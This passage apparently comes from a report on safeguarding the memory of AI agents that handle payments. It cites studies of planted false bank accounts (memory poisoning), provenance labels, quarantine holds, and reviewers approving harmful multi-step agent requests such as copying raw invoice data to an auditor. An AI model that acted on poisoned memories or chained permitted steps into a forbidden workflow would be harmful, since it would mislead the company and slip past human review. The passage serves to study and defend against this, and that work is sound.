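A strict filter can also lose true facts. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six models as office assistants that handled payments and read outside documents. One, GPT-6 Luna, saved nearly all the contact addresses but none of the eight genuine bank accounts that companies had sent. An operator might prefer to store such facts and restrict their use.

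The software can record the provenance of every note. Lin and colleagues describe memory formats that attach the source, version, sensitivity and date when the agent writes an item. Every later check depends on this record, though it doesn't prevent wrong notes.

### Before first reuse

A reviewer who checks a note when it is needed, rather than when it is stored, knows what it is for and can ignore notes that nobody needs. A hold makes this possible by keeping agents from using the note before the review. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) calls this quarantine, in which an item stays in storage but is inactive. It places gates where items are written, retrieved, moved into a team's shared memory and reused by another agent. An operator who guarded only one of these points would leave the others open as ways around the check.

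Motwani measured the benefits and drawbacks of such limits. Each model completed five runs of 60 simulated sessions. Each run contained 30 planted items, such as false bank accounts, and later requests gave the model the chance to use them.

With no protection, between 2 and 93 percent of the planted items led to a wrong action, depending on the model. The software then labeled each memory by origin and showed the model the labels. This cut the rate to 1 percent or less for four models, but only to 15 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. Finally, the software blocked the agent from acting on an outside fact until the user had confirmed it. Planted items then succeeded only when the simulated user approved a bad request, which happened often enough to affect only Llama, at about 5 percent. Labels are therefore weak protection if the operator doesn't know how the model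 treats them, and a model update can change how it treats them.

When nobody was attacking, the restriction also lowered the share of requests the agents completed without involving the user, from between 89 and 100 percent to 86 percent. Almost all of this drop came from the 15 genuine outside facts in each run. Each fact required one exchange with the user the first time an action depended on it. After that, the software treated the fact as the user's own statement and didn't ask again. The number of questions therefore depended on how many outside facts the agent used, not on how many requests it carried out.

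Motwani's simulated user always knew the right answer, but a real employee might confirm a false account number by reading it back from the email that contained it. Relying on the email would do no harm in the case of the purchasing note, because the email was correct and the agent had misread it.

The restriction applied only to actions, so the agent could still use unconfirmed facts in drafts. This lets work continue, but the drafts join the note's influence set. An operator could also limit how many items may depend on an unreviewed note. The limit has to count both direct and indirect dependents, or a hundred orders could rely on a single summary of the note. In the earlier day-by-day example, removing the original took 5 and repairing each derived artifact took 4. With a limit of two dependents, undoing a fault would never take more than 5 + 2 × 4 = 13. An action whose fault was discovered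 on day 5 would then be worth 10 − 0.2 × 13 = 7.4 instead of −10, provided that the fault did no harm before then.

The software can block less legitimate work if it traces origins in more detail. *MemLineage* (2026) signs each memory, records what it was derived from, and checks at each sensitive action whether the origins of the retrieved memories permit that action. In the paper's simulated attacks, this was as secure as cruder methods that restrict everything after the agent reads one suspect item, and it interfered less with harmless recall.

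The agent may not need its own note if the company keeps a reference record that the agent can read but not change. Lin and colleagues describe VerificAgent, in which people audit memories and then freeze them. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) ranks sources for coding agents in this order: live program output, facts established in the current session, documents and memory, and what the model learned in training. The agent has to verify a claim from an old document before acting on it.

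The manufacturer could keep a table of payment terms that employees enter from signed contracts, and have the ordering software take the terms from there. A misread email could then produce a wrong note but not a wrong order. However, employees would have to keep the table up to date. Until they enter a supplier's new terms, the old entry will override a correct note, and people may trust the old entry more because only employees can edit the table.

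### Before summarizing

A summary can spread one bad note and hide its origin, so the step where notes are merged into a summary is a natural place for a check. The experiments on hostile discussions showed that cleaning text before a model summarizes it can work much better than cleaning the summary.

Motwani found that merging can also spoil good information. When the software combined a user's own statement with an outside fact, the result inherited the lower level of trust and an expiry date. Cautious models then asked the user again. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, 80 of 155 exchanges with the user were about details the user had already supplied. The repeated questions stopped when the software kept confirmed and unconfirmed facts separate.

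The merge should also keep the original entries. *MoM* (2026) points out that if software overwrites entries when it consolidates them, the memory alone is not enough to recover from a wrong decision. The purchasing agent could leave unconfirmed terms out of its weekly summary, list the sources of everything it includes, and keep the original notes.

Even if every note is correct, the model may misread one while summarizing. It may also combine notes that conflict, which Lin and colleagues warn can happen even when each entry has passed a check individually. An operator therefore can't treat a summary as confirmed just because the notes behind it were.

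### Before an outside commitment

A reviewer who checks an order just before it goes out can still stop anything the company couldn't recall afterward. But a plain approval request usually omits the history that would show what is wrong with the order.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this history helps. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and, several steps later, asks to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

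| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers the history. Linking the steps added a further gain, but it could be due to chance, and it disappeared for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests in each format. The purchasing orders involve such a chain, since the error reached them through a note, a summary and a template.

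The software could also block actions itself, using the same record of what each file came from. With one agent, this cut the number of runs with a forbidden action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100. Without the links between files, the software detected 60 percent of multi-step violations, down from 86 percent. A check late in a run therefore relies on a record of file origins kept from the start.

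This software compares an action with restrictions the user has stated. Nobody had told the purchasing agent not to pay in advance, so the software would have had no restriction to apply. And if an employee refuses an order, the template will produce the same error in the next one unless someone traces the error to the template.

### After discovery

Once someone has found the mistake, the priority is to stop further use, as MemoRepair does by withdrawing dependents before it rebuilds them. *PLACEMEM* (2026) recommends doing the same for search indexes and cached results as well as summaries.

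Removing planted items from the memory of Motwani's agents depended on earlier record-keeping. After the last session, the software tried to withdraw everything that came from the documents with planted items. Without provenance, 67 to 93 percent of the planted items the agents had saved stayed in memory because their notes named no source, while none stayed with provenance. Motwani didn't measure how many correct memories were also removed. Some probably were, since the software assigned sources by session, and a true fact noted in the same session as a planted item would have had the same source.

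An operator can instead return the agent to an earlier point, using *ChronoMem* (2026) for its memory or *L3M* (2026) for its logged file changes. Neither can take back what has already left the system. L3M only adds to its log, so a rewind leaves the record of the mistake intact, which would help in measuring detection delay.

### The purchasing agent under two arrangements

Suppose the manufacturer bases approval on action type, using Waghmare and Sufi's classes. The agent reads the email (R0) and stores the wrong note (R1). The summary and the template are also R1, so the agent writes both and reports doing so. Sending content to an outsider is R4, so an employee must approve each of the six orders. All six requests arrive after the error has spread, and none mentions the email.

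In Hossain and colleagues' study, people given plain requests missed the error 55 percent of the time. If the employee did the same and each decision were independent, about 1.2 wrong orders would go out on average before the first refusal, and the chance that all six went out would be 3 percent. The real chance of missing all six is likely much higher because the decisions wouldn't be independent. The orders look alike, and an employee who doesn't know the supplier's terms on Monday probably won't know them on Thursday.

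Suppose the manufacturer holds notes on payment terms until someone has compared them with the contract. On the first day, the employee sees one note next to the document that contradicts it. They correct the note before the agent writes the summary, so the template and all six orders are correct.

Holding the note for a check may take about as much attention as approving each order. People needed 33 seconds per request when they saw the linked history, so approving six orders would take 198 seconds. If comparing the note with the contract takes 180 seconds (an invented figure), the hold takes less time once the agent uses the note for at least six orders. Plain requests took 16 seconds each, which raises the break-even point to about 11 orders, but people's judgments were worst on those requests.

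This comparison assumes that the manufacturer holds only the notes that matter. If the agent writes 40 notes a week and 5 of them concern prices, payment terms or bank details, checking those 5 takes 15 minutes and checking all 40 takes two hours. An employee who had to check all 40 every week would probably start to approve them the way the reviewers of AI-written code did. The rule that picks the notes can also miss one that matters, for example if the agent mentions advance payment in a note about delivery dates.

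The hold also delays orders. If the agent needs the supplier's terms for an urgent order that afternoon, the manufacturer can have someone check the note immediately or approve the order directly. Direct approval is also better for a supplier the manufacturer will use only once, because no later order would benefit from a checked note.
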